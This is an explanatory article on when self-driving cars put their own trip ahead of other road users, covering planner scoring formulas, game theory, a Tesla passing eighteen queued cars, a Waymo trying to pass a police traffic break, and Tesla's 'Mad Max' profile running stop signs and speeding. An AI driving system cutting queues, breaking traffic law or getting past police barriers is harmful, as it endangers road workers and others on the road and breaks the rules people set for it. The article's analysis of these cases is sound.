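# Self-serving and cooperative behaviour in self-driving cars

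## What it means for a self-driving car to put its own trip first

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and choose manoeuvres. In a supervised car, a human must watch the road and remains responsible, while a driverless car needs nobody at the wheel. Both kinds drive in mixed traffic, among human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and make the same small choices people do, such as whether to take a gap or leave it for a merging car. Most of these choices save one person a few seconds by delaying another. Driving is self-serving when it gains time or space for the car's own trip and leaves other road users worse off.

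Debate about the ethics of these cars long centred on rare, unavoidable crashes in which software must choose whom to hit. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in an essay republished by Smithsonian magazine, calls such extreme situations a distraction and argues that the hard questions lie in mundane ones like the crosswalk. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue similarly in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that self-driving cars distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the question of how to distribute it. A car that brakes hard at every doubt protects the pedestrian in front but passes some risk and delay to the driver behind.

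### How a planner picks a manoeuvre

The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's manoeuvres. It generates candidate paths for the next few seconds, predicts where other road users will be, discards the paths that look dangerous or impossible, and scores the rest with a formula called the objective function. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), which describes a research system of this type, writes the final step as τ* = arg max s(τ, o). This means that the car follows the trajectory τ with the highest score s, given the sensor observations o.

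Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, set out a complete example. Their system combines two planners. One follows hand-written rules and builds 15 candidates from five target speeds and three positions in the lane; the other is a neural network. A shared check rejects any proposal that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, and if nothing survives, the car makes an emergency stop. The surviving proposals get a score that, leaving aside some penalties, comes to

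S = (7T + 5P + 2C) / 14

where T stands for time to collision, P for progress along the route and C for comfort, each between 0 and 1.

Suppose the car is behind a slow lorry and another car is coming up in the next lane. "Wait" means staying behind the lorry until the other car has passed. "Go" means moving out in front of the other car, with a collision predicted in 2.1 seconds if nobody adjusts. The weights below come from *Mosaic*, except for the changed weight on progress in the last column. The values for the two manoeuvres are invented.

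| Manoeuvre | T | P | C | Score, progress weight 5 | Score, progress weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.786 | 0.760 |
| Go | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.779 | 0.780 |

The road, the lorry and the other driver are the same in both columns. At a weight of 5, waiting scores (7 + 2 + 2)/14 and going scores (4.9 + 4 + 2)/14, so the car waits. At a weight of 6, the divisor becomes 15 and going scores higher, so the car goes. The two options score equally at a weight of 5.25.

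This formula accounts for the other driver only as someone the car might hit. If she has to ease off for four seconds, no number in the table changes. The forecast behind the safety check also moves every other road user forward at constant speed, so it never includes any delay the car causes them. Giving way lowers the car's score, because it reduces P and because one of the penalties marks down paths that come close to a standstill. Engineers have written formulas that weigh other drivers' interests, but a planner can score very well on the standard tests without one, as *Mosaic* does.

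Weights like these work as exchange rates. The planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) compares at most 40 candidates per scene and adds up weighted penalties, with a weight of 100 on collision, 10 on clearance and 1 each on progress and comfort. Progress enters as metres divided by 50. A collision that is certain to happen therefore counts as much as 5,000 metres of route, and driving the whole stretch two metres from the nearest road user, when four metres would carry no penalty, is worthwhile if it gains more than 125 metres. The weighting thus sets how much of other people's comfort the car will trade for its own progress, even if nobody intended it to.

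The priorities of commercial systems are harder to determine. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, trains its driving software in simulation with rewards and penalties, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and a "Critic", a program that looks for bad driving, including legal violations, halting progress and uncomfortable braking. The examples don't include delay to other people, though the company also uses feedback from "riders and communities", which could cover it. Neither post gives any weights. Some competitors rely more on a single "end-to-end" network, as a Waymo vice president complained in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such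 a network may contain no list of weights, in which case its priorities come from the examples and rewards in its training.

The car's "own goals" is shorthand for whatever its objective function scores or its training rewarded, both of which people chose.

### Whose interests the car serves

A car's "own trip" is shorthand for the interests of at least three parties. The passenger wants to arrive. The owner may want that too, along with low wear and no fines. The company that operates the car wants many paid trips, few complaints and a licence to keep operating. In a private car with its owner aboard, passenger and owner are one person, and the manufacturer mostly wants that person to stay satisfied. In a robotaxi they are separate, and their interests can differ. A rider who is enjoying the view may not mind two minutes behind a bus, while the company loses two minutes in which the car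 could be earning. Waymo has reason to care about that lost time, because Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes it, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, as Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

Self-driving cars often travel without a passenger. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, using data from California's utilities regulator, that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in the state in the third quarter had no rider aboard. If an empty car squeezes ahead of a cyclist, the time saved benefits the company, or perhaps a customer waiting a few streets away, so loyalty to a passenger does not justify the manoeuvre.

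Whoever benefits, it helps to keep three kinds of conduct apart:

- **Assertive and harmless.** The car claims gaps and its turn promptly, and nobody loses anything to which they had a claim. A car that moves off at once when its turn comes at a four-way stop even saves time for the drivers behind it.
- **Lawful but unfair.** The car breaks no rule but takes more than its share. In slow traffic, for instance, it closes every gap so that a driver in a side street, who has no right of way (no entitlement to go first), cannot get out.
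- **Unlawful.** The car takes what the law gives to someone else, as when it presses through a crosswalk in front of a pedestrian who has the right of way.

In borderline cases, whether a car is putting its own trip first depends on facts that a camera may not show, such as how long the driver in the side street has already waited. A car that misreads a row of cones may hold up a whole street without saving itself any time, but this is an error rather than self-serving behaviour.

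### Three games that drivers play

Game theory helps explain why sensible drivers or planners can obstruct one another. In each table below, the car chooses a row and the other driver chooses a column. The first number is the car's payoff and the second is the other driver's, with higher numbers being better. The type of game depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes.

Two cars can face a prisoner's dilemma when they reach a congested junction from different streets. Each can wait at the line or push in and block the junction.

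| | Other holds back | Other pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| **Car holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Car pushes in** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A driver scores more by pushing in, whatever the other driver does (4 points rather than 3 if the other holds back, 1 rather than 0 if the other pushes in). So both push in and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by both holding back. The classic remedy is to fine anyone who pushes in. With a fine of 2 points, holding back scores more either way.

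*Stag hunt.* Two lanes narrow to one, and each driver can leave a gap so that the lanes alternate smoothly, or close up.

| | Other leaves a gap | Other closes up |
|---|---|---|
| **Car leaves a gap** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Car closes up** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative neighbour, since doing so yields 2 and cooperating yields 4. The obstacle is the fear of being the only one to leave a gap. With these payoffs, leaving a gap is the better choice when the chance that the other driver will do the same exceeds one half, so cooperation depends more on confidence in the other driver than on punishment.

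*Game of chicken.* Two cars meet on a street that parked vehicles have narrowed to a single lane, and each can yield or go.

| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Car goes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

When two drivers meet where only one can go first, each wants the other to yield, and the worst outcome follows if neither does. A driver does best to yield if the other will certainly go, and to go if the other will certainly yield. Reputation therefore matters, and a car known to be timid will wait a lot. Right-of-way rules prevent most of these conflicts by settling in advance who goes first, but they do not cover every narrow street.

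The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both social dilemmas, in which all do better if all cooperate, but each party is tempted to act selfishly or afraid to cooperate alone. It isn't obvious which of the two a real encounter is. A merge may be a stag hunt when drivers are patient and a prisoner's dilemma when they are in a hurry, and a remedy for one can be useless in the other.

### Three views of what the car owes to others

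On one view, the car is its passenger's agent, like a taxi driver or lawyer who works for a client within the law and isn't expected to serve the other side equally. The argument is that the passenger chose the car and may have paid for it, other cars will favour their own passengers just as much, and the law protects everyone from excess. Its weak point is the reliance on law, because traffic law leaves a great deal open. Human drivers settle the rest through custom, eye contact and embarrassment about being rude, but a planner has none of these unless someone adds a substitute to its objective.

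Another view is that the car should weigh everyone's time equally. If letting a bus out delays one passenger by five seconds and saves forty people five seconds each, the car should let it out. This rule is impartial and easy to put into a formula, at least where the car can estimate the delays. It has a commercial problem, though, because surveys about crash dilemmas suggest that people approve of impartial cars but would rather ride in ones that put their passengers first. A deeper objection is that minimising total delay can leave one person waiting a long time. Suppose ten cars on a main road would each lose three seconds by letting a driver out of a side street, which would save her twenty. Stopping would add 30 seconds of delay to save 20, so under this rule the cars should drive on. The same calculation applies to the next ten cars, and she could be stuck there until rush hour ends.

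The remaining view is that the car should follow shared rules, such as taking turns, whatever the totals. The driver in the side street gets to go because it is her turn. Rules also make cars predictable, which matters in a game of chicken. Himmelreich's essay lends this view some support, though it does not prescribe any rule. Himmelreich argues that because the hard questions concern everyone in a city or society, the city or society has to agree on the answers in a way that balances competing interests. That makes a car's driving style more a political matter than a private one. But rules cause waste when they fit the moment badly, and they are hard to write. "Slow down near a crosswalk" is enough for a human, but software needs a speed, a distance and a probability that someone will step out. Training a car to imitate human drivers does not avoid the problem, because people yield differently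 from place to place and, according to several studies, depending on the pedestrian's age, race and income.

All three views condemn the unlawful cases, and all can accept the harmless assertive ones. They part over conduct that is lawful but unfair.

### One habit, many cars

When a company changes a weight in its driving software, it changes how every car running that software behaves at every junction those cars cross. The effect is much wider than that of one human driver's bad habit, so choosing the weight is more like setting policy than a matter of manners.

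Self-driving cars already operate on a large scale. Waymo (2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, and Hong reports that Waymo's service covers 15 US cities and provided 15 million rides in 2025. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives a figure of more than 500,000 weekly paid rides earlier in 2026, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. Waymo says little about the size of its fleet, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Hubbard reports that in California, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, its busiest month there, and drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also run robotaxis.

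Suppose a software quirk delays other people by two seconds per ride. Over California's September rides, that adds up to about 850 hours. A commuter with the same quirk who made sixty trips a month would delay others by two minutes in total. Waymo's safety statistics would not include this delay, because they compare crashes with human benchmarks. Because the software is copied across the fleet, a correction can also reach every car, whereas no campaign for courteous driving has ever reached every human driver.

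Faults show most clearly that cars in a fleet run copies of the same software. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway on 5 November 2026. A day later, a video showed another Waymo trying to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The car appeared to be putting its own trip first, but the footage cannot show whether the software misjudged the scene or gave too high a score to moving forward. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred all of Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways until the company demonstrates effective corrections. The same day,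 Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every market where it offered them.

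## Cutting a queue: the Tesla that passed eighteen waiting cars

A video that circulated in May 2024 shows a Tesla approaching a long line of cars waiting to turn left. The Tesla, running version 12.3.6 of the supervised software sold as Full Self-Driving, drove past 18 of the waiting cars, merged at the front and made the turn. AI DRIVR, an online channel that films Tesla's software in use, recorded the drive. *FSD V12 shown casually sneaking to the front* (Reeves, 2024) describes it and the reactions to it. Many viewers thought the move was illegal at worst and rude at best. Others considered it part of ordinary driving, and one remarked that some slow driver always leaves a gap.

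Reeves does not say where this happened or how the lanes were marked. In many places it is an offence to cross a solid line into a turning lane, while crossing a dashed line may only be bad manners. The Tesla therefore either broke the law or acted lawfully but unfairly. Reeves also does not report whether the person at the wheel, who remained responsible, welcomed the manoeuvre or was too surprised to stop it.

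The software may have learned to cut queues from human drivers. InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving Version 12.3*, which discusses another AI DRIVR video, describes this generation of the software as much less hesitant than before, closer to human driving and sometimes riskier. Recordings of human drivers would include some who pass a queue and merge late, and a network trained on them could reproduce this even though nobody had written impatience into its objective function. This is an inference, because other causes would have produced the same footage. The route instruction may have come too late and left the car in the wrong lane, the software may have mistaken a standing queue for ordinary slow traffic, or its objective function may have put a high weight on progress.

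### The Waymo at the traffic break

In another case, on 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo tried to get past a California Highway Patrol (CHP) traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or stop every lane while a crew deals with a hazard ahead. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the Waymo reached the stopped cars near John Daly Boulevard, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. One patrol car swerved into the opening, and the Waymo then stayed in line.

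Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, relaying a report by NBC Bay Area, attributes the traffic break to debris on the road, whereas Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* mentions a construction vehicle and workers standing on the freeway. Jalopnik also describes the Waymo as speeding, but this is uncertain because a copy of the video on Reddit is labelled as sped up, as Richman notes in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic*. It is unclear whether anyone was riding in the car.

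If the Waymo had got through, it would probably not have lengthened the wait for the drivers behind it. The harm would have fallen on anyone working on the road ahead, who relied on the patrol cars to keep traffic away. Jalopnik argues that police would have stopped and ticketed a human who tried this, but the Waymo had no driver to cite, and Potter found no report of a citation.

The consequences came instead from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which named the incident among its reasons for the freeway ban of 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after similar incidents in May. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the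 Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In its statement to both outlets, Waymo mentioned construction zones on another freeway, U.S. 101, but not the traffic break.

A similar incident happened on I-280 a year earlier, as The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) describes. On 30 August 2025 a grass fire closed the freeway in both directions, and officers escorted stranded drivers the wrong way back to an exit. A Waymo tried to drive along the shoulder, apparently to avoid the traffic, but other cars were using the shoulder to get back to the exit. The Waymo had to reverse out of their way, and a CHP officer eventually took over and steered it off the freeway. In this case the attempt to get ahead did obstruct other people during an evacuation.

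### What the other drivers lose

Suppose one car leaves the turning lane every two seconds. The Tesla would have left 36 seconds after the first of the 18 waiting cars, so it saves 36 seconds by going first. Each of the 18 drivers it passed moves back one place and loses 2 seconds, for a combined loss of 36 seconds. Drivers who arrived after the Tesla lose nothing, because the same number of cars go ahead of them either way, so the total waiting time is unchanged.

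A traffic light spreads the loss less evenly. Suppose a green arrow lets ten cars through every 90 seconds. Seventeen of the drivers still lose 2 seconds each, but the driver who was tenth in line now misses the arrow and waits 72 seconds longer. The Tesla, which would have been ninth through on the second arrow, saves 106 seconds. The other drivers' losses again add up to the time the Tesla saves, but one driver bears about two thirds of them.

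A planner that minimised total delay would therefore not penalise cutting in. If it counted people instead of cars, it would sometimes favour cutting in. For example, a car with four people aboard that passes 18 lone drivers saves its occupants a total of 144 person-seconds and delays those drivers by a total of 36. The viewer's remark about slow drivers strengthens the case. When someone near the front of the queue is slow to move up and leaves room for an extra car, a car that fills the space may use a slot at the junction that would otherwise have been wasted, in which case nobody behind is delayed.

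The calculation changes if the car has to wait for a gap. Suppose it stands in the through lane for 10 seconds with six cars stuck behind it. Those drivers lose 60 seconds in total, with no matching gain for anyone else. That is more than the 36 seconds the manoeuvre could have saved.

The planner cannot be sure of a gap when it pulls out to pass the queue. Li, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple criteria decision-making for lane-change model*, give a formula for a related problem, the chance that a driver who leaves a lane can get back in time:

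P = 1 − e^(−α·T·S)

Here T is the average time between cars in the lane, S is the distance left and α is a constant. With 2 seconds between cars and an invented α of 0.01 per metre-second, the chance of getting in is 86% when 100 metres remain and 33% when 20 remain. The further the car drives past the queue, the more it gains if it gets in, but the more likely it is to end up blocking the through lane.

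### Why the order of arrival matters

Total delay does not rule out queue-cutting in general, so the objection needs another basis, and the simplest is fairness. Under first come, first served, a driver's place depends only on when she arrived, which everyone nearby can check, so nobody has to compare the importance of their errands. The Tesla took a place that 18 people had a better claim to, and nothing suggests that its trip was more urgent than theirs.

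Queueing theory gives another reason. In 1962 the mathematician John Kingman showed that changing the order of service leaves the average wait the same, provided the order doesn't depend on how long each customer takes to serve. Among such orders, first come, first served gives the smallest variance in waiting times. Suppose three cars reach a red light at 0, 10 and 20 seconds. The light turns green at 30 seconds and they leave two seconds apart.

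| Order of leaving | Wait of first arrival | Wait of second | Wait of third | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 30 s | 22 s | 14 s | 22 s | 43 s² |
| Last arrival goes first | 32 s | 24 s | 10 s | 22 s | 83 s² |

Cutting makes waiting times more uneven, because the driver who has already waited longest waits longer still while the newcomer waits even less. This matters to people who must arrive on time, since they have to allow for bad days as well as average ones. A single cut hardly changes how much time they need to allow, but regular cutting would.

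Queue-cutting could easily become a regular practice, because seeing it encourages other drivers to copy it. If ten cars push in at the front, every driver who stays in line waits 20 seconds longer, and staying in line looks worse each time this happens. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as at the blocked junction. Queue-cutting can spread until so many drivers are trying to merge from the through lane that they block traffic going straight on. Ten cars that each hold up six others for 10 seconds cause 600 car-seconds of delay.

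### When people accept an intruder

People in queues object to intruders less often than their indignation would suggest. In a study published in 1986, the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues had assistants push into waiting lines. PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, which summarises the experiment, calls the rate of objection to a single intruder remarkably low, even though the researchers counted dirty looks as objections. When two people pushed in together, the rate almost doubled, to 91%. The researchers also placed assistants in the line, posing as ordinary customers, who let the intruder in ahead of them without complaint. The more of these assistants stood between the intruder and the next real customer, the fewer objections there were.

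A driver who leaves room for the Tesla has much the same role as the silent assistant. She delays herself by two seconds and, if she is at the front, also delays each of the 17 drivers behind her, who had no say. Most of them are too far back to do more than honk. So one driver letting the car in is weak evidence that the other drivers accepted it.

People who say nothing when someone cuts a queue may still resent it. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, studied people who waited overnight for good places at a rock concert, and found that they treated first come, first served as a matter of fair procedure. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the fans were as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead, although an intruder behind them didn't affect their own place. They also said they would mind more if they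 had been waiting longer. The fans had a great deal at stake and were answering questions about imagined intrusions, so their answers probably overstate the anger people would feel over two seconds at a traffic light. But they show that lost time is only part of what people object to. Milgram's results fit with this if many people resent an intrusion but leave the protest to whoever stands right behind the intruder.

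There are intrusions that people would willingly allow, such as one by somebody on the way to hospital. Allon and Hanany took up the norms around pushing in in *Cutting in Line* (2012), a paper whose references include work on repeated games, in which the same players meet again and again. The general logic of such games is that I let you in today because I expect the same when I am in a hurry. It needs some way to recognise real urgency and to remember who abuses the favour. Strangers in traffic can do neither very well. A robotaxi is in an odd position here, because other drivers can recognise the fleet even when they have never met that particular car. If its cars push in often, people may stop leaving gaps for all of them. (Drivers can also agree or pay to change places, which is a matter for systems that manage junctions.)

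### Courtesy as a number

Traffic researchers have put consideration for other drivers into a formula. A classic example is MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes", which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007 for use in traffic simulations. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, explain that it starts with a safety check: the car may not change lane if the driver behind it in the new lane would have to brake harder than a set limit, about 4 m/s². A car that passes this check compares what everyone gains and loses. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, write the comparison as

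(ã_c − a_c) + p · [(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > Δa

Each a is a car's acceleration now, and each ã is its acceleration after the lane change. The letter c stands for the car that may change lanes, n for its new follower and o for its old one. The threshold Δa prevents lane changes for trivial gains. The politeness factor p is the weight the rule gives to the two followers.

Suppose a lane change would increase the car's acceleration by 1.5 m/s². The car behind it in the new lane would lose 2.0 m/s², and the car behind it in the old lane would gain 0.3 m/s² because it would have more room. The threshold is 0.1 m/s².

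| Politeness factor p | Left side of the rule | Compared with 0.1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | higher | Change lane |
| 0.5 | 1.5 + 0.5 × (−2.0 + 0.3) = 0.65 | higher | Change lane |
| 1 | 1.5 + 1 × (−2.0 + 0.3) = −0.2 | lower | Stay |

The car moves into the gap if p is below about 0.82 and stays in its lane if p is higher. At p = 0 it ignores its neighbours once the safety check is satisfied, and at p = 1 it counts their braking as much as its own. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017) describes drivers with a p above 1 as altruistic and those with a p below 0 as malicious, because the latter change lanes to make others brake. Simulations typically use values between 0 and 0.5, at which the car in this example would move into the gap. Treiber and Kesting note that most other lane-changing models correspond to p = 0.

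The accelerations come from a model of how people follow the car ahead. Kesting and colleagues use the Intelligent Driver Model, in which a driver speeds up towards her preferred speed and brakes when the gap in front becomes smaller than she wants. With their settings for a normal driver, someone travelling at a steady 36 km/h keeps a gap of about 17 metres. If a car at the same speed cuts in and leaves her 11 metres, she brakes at roughly 2 m/s², which is the loss in the example.

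The rule can also help to tell selfish lane changes from mistakes. In InsideEVs' *‘Constantly’: Woman Says Her Tesla Always Cuts Off People*, an owner complains that her car moves right, in front of someone slightly behind in that lane, when the road ahead of her is empty. With nothing to overtake, the car gains almost nothing by moving, so the rule would keep it in its lane even at p = 0. If her description is accurate, a route instruction or a misjudged gap would explain the lane change better than impatience.

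The formula has a serious gap for queues, though, because it includes one new follower but nobody behind her, so it would leave out 17 of the 18 drivers the Tesla delayed. If the rule included all 18 and each lost 2.0 m/s², a p of 0.04 would be enough to keep the car out. MOBIL also measures changes in acceleration at one moment, not lost time or lost turns. A stationary driver who wasn't about to move loses no acceleration when a car cuts in ahead of her, but she does lose her place in the queue.

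Even in moving traffic, a lane change can affect cars further back more than the car directly behind. Kesting and colleagues describe how a single lane change can start a stop-and-go wave in dense traffic. The new follower brakes to restore the gap, the next driver reacts late and brakes a little harder, and so on until cars further back come to a standstill. The jam then travels backwards at about 15 km/h. In a similar demonstration by Treiber and Kesting, one car brakes for no reason and is unaffected by the jam that follows. They add that its driver is probably unaware of having caused it.

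Li and colleagues consider MOBIL suitable only for highways and propose a broader courtesy term for city streets. It adds up how much closer each vehicle affected by a lane change gets to its desired speed. A driver who wants to go at 50 km/h and slows from 20 to 10 scores (30 − 40)/30, or about −0.33, so 18 such drivers would score −6. A planner reaches that total only if its designers include all 18 drivers in the sum, and raising the politeness factor can't make up for any they leave out.

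### The merge where using the empty lane is right

Passing a line of waiting cars can be correct at roadworks. When two lanes narrow to one, traffic engineers recommend the zipper merge: drivers use both lanes up to the point where one ends, then take turns. Spitznagel's *It Isn't Cutting in Line* cites a long-running programme in Minnesota that reports up to 40% shorter backups. This is partly because the cars fill two lanes instead of one, so a line of 60 becomes two lines of 30. The narrow stretch still lets through one car at a time, so a shorter backup doesn't by itself shorten anyone's journey, but it is less likely to block the previous exit.

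Drivers still often resent late merging. Tom Vanderbilt, who wrote a book on driving behaviour, tells Spitznagel that people apply their everyday idea of cutting in line to traffic. The resentful drivers have a point when everybody else has already merged, because a car that then uses the empty lane passes the whole line and takes someone's place, even though it follows the engineers' advice. If both lanes are full, alternating roughly preserves the order of arrival, so drivers no longer have that reason for resentment. The merge is then the stag hunt described earlier. Spitznagel mentions a 2024 study, sponsored by the Federal Highway Administration, in which electronic signs encouraged drivers to take turns.

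A planner that detects only a slow line beside an open lane can't distinguish between the turning queue, the closing lane and the traffic break. It also has to determine where the open lane leads and who controls it.

| | Queue for a turn | Closing lane | Police traffic break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open lane ahead | Continues past the turn | Ends | Leads to a hazard |
| Who decides the order | Order of arrival | Alternation at the merge | The officers |
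| What the car should do | Join at the back | Use the lane to its end, then take turns | Stay behind the patrol cars |

Li and colleagues distinguish lanes that lead to the same stretch of road from lanes that don't. They treat a change between lanes that lead to the same stretch only as a way to gain speed, whereas a change between other lanes may put the driver on a different route. The two lanes of a zipper merge both feed the single lane beyond it, while a turning lane and a through lane lead to different roads. A planner could use this test to decide whether passing a line of cars is ordinary overtaking or queue-cutting.

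A map of lane connections would cover many permanent junctions, but roadworks and police closures may appear without warning, and cars still find it difficult to interpret the cones, signs and patrol cars that mark them. CBS News reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after its software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The car must also distinguish a queue from a line of parked delivery vans, because waiting behind parked vans helps nobody. Brake lights, turn signals and movement at the front are useful clues, though each can mislead.

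Sometimes a car will detect too late that the line it has just passed was the queue for its own turn. A considerate driver would then carry on and turn somewhere else. This may delay the passenger by a few minutes, far more than the 36 seconds at stake in the queue, so a planner that scores only progress will always squeeze in. But the car made the mistake, and if it drives on, it doesn't delay the 18 people in line.

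## Tesla's driving profiles: how pushy the owner may set the car

The driver of the Tesla in the turning queue may not have wanted it to push in. Since October 2025, owners have been able to ask Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving software for pushier or gentler driving by choosing one of five profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max.

Electrek's *Tesla brings back ‘Mad Max’ ‘Full Self-Driving’ mode that ignores speed limits* reports that Sloth arrived with version 14 of the software and Mad Max about a week later, with version 14.1.2. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* reports that a Tesla owner posted the release notes on 16 October. The notes describe Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY" but give no figures. The name dates from 2018, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, presented a Mad Max setting for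 the older Autopilot system as a way to handle difficult traffic, such as in Los Angeles.

"More frequent lane changes" could affect other drivers in two quite different ways, as the MOBIL rule from the last section shows. A car following that rule changes lanes more often if its engineers lower the threshold Δa, the minimum gain it requires for a lane change. Suppose a lane change would gain the car 0.3 m/s² without slowing anyone else. The car would stay in its lane with a threshold of 0.4 m/s² but change lanes with a threshold of 0.1 m/s². Lowering the politeness factor p also produces more lane changes, but some of them force other drivers to brake. Tesla's neural network may contain neither number, but it could still have learned either behaviour, and an owner who selects Mad Max can't tell which.

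### What owners noticed

Electrek reported that within a day of the release, people had seen cars in Mad Max mode roll through stop signs and exceed the speed limit by more than 15 mph. On a later version, Klender, who covers Tesla for the news site Teslarati, sometimes had to switch down to Hurry, partly because the car tried to pass slower traffic on the right.

Milder profiles drew complaints too. An owner told the US road safety regulator in October 2025 that Standard often speeds on highways and changes lanes aggressively to pass slower cars, according to a copy of the complaint in vindecoder.site's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025). But Teslarati describes a version in which Hurry would not go more than 10 mph over the limit on freeways and routinely held up traffic. Profiles also change from one update to the next. *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, an article on the Chinese technology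 site IT之家, mentions owners who find Standard too fast and others whose cars drive below the limit in Mad Max. These anecdotes cover several versions of the software and don't establish how often any profile breaks the law.

### What the regulator asked

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, contacted Tesla about Mad Max within days. Shepardson, in *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*, reported on 24 October 2025 that the agency was gathering information and considered the human driver "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law. Tesla did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, but it had reposted a message that praised the mode for weaving through traffic and recommended it to anyone running late. NHTSA appears to have published no result of this inquiry.

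A wider investigation had begun on 7 October, shortly before Mad Max came out. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened it, covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries. Most reports concern cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In some cases the car seems to have stopped at the red light and then driven on. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the software was misreading the signal there rather than driving impatiently.

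In December, NHTSA sent Tesla eleven requests in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). They cover red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and railway crossings, but don't mention speeding or the profiles. For each incident, Tesla must supply 33 items, including the software version and the delay between a warning and the violation. The profile in use isn't one of them, although the vehicle logs NHTSA also requested might reveal it.

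Tesla repeatedly asked for more time. In January it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and was getting through about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). In a memo of 20 March, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question about individual crashes to 17 April. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, whose timeline runs to October 2026, lists no outcome.

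In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation, into how the software copes with poor visibility, from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that NHTSA takes this step when it has found enough to suggest that a safety problem may be real. The traffic-violation investigation apparently remains at the earlier stage. The federal records are redacted, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from them. So it is still unclear whether Mad Max leads to more violations than Standard.

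### Why the owner might be entitled to choose

The argument for letting the owner decide how the car drives starts with her responsibility for it. The car acts for her, and she pays the fine if it speeds and may be liable if it crashes. Human drivers, nervous or brisk, already choose their own style within the law. A timid setting also causes problems for others, as Teslarati's complaint about Hurry illustrates.

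After getting a speeding ticket, a contributor to Electrek (2026) accepted that he is responsible for the car but argued that Tesla should then give him back control over its speed. Earlier versions let owners choose how far above the limit the car could go, and version 14 removed that setting. According to TechRadar's *»Det var ikke mig, der kørte«*, his car was in the Standard profile when it reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. A profile gives the owner much less precise control, because she picks a name and Tesla decides what it means, sometimes changing the meaning in an update.

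Tesla does not intend to bring back the maximum-speed setting. Teslarati reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called such a setting "an anti pattern" in August 2026 and said the company was working on learning each user's implied preferences instead. A car that learned these preferences well would suit its owner better, but it would be harder to tell what she had chosen. If she never brakes when the car tailgates, she may like tailgating, or she may not have been watching the road.

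Police have so far paid little attention to such distinctions. In August 2026, officers in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver insisted that the software had been driving, but the department replied that he was still legally responsible, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*.

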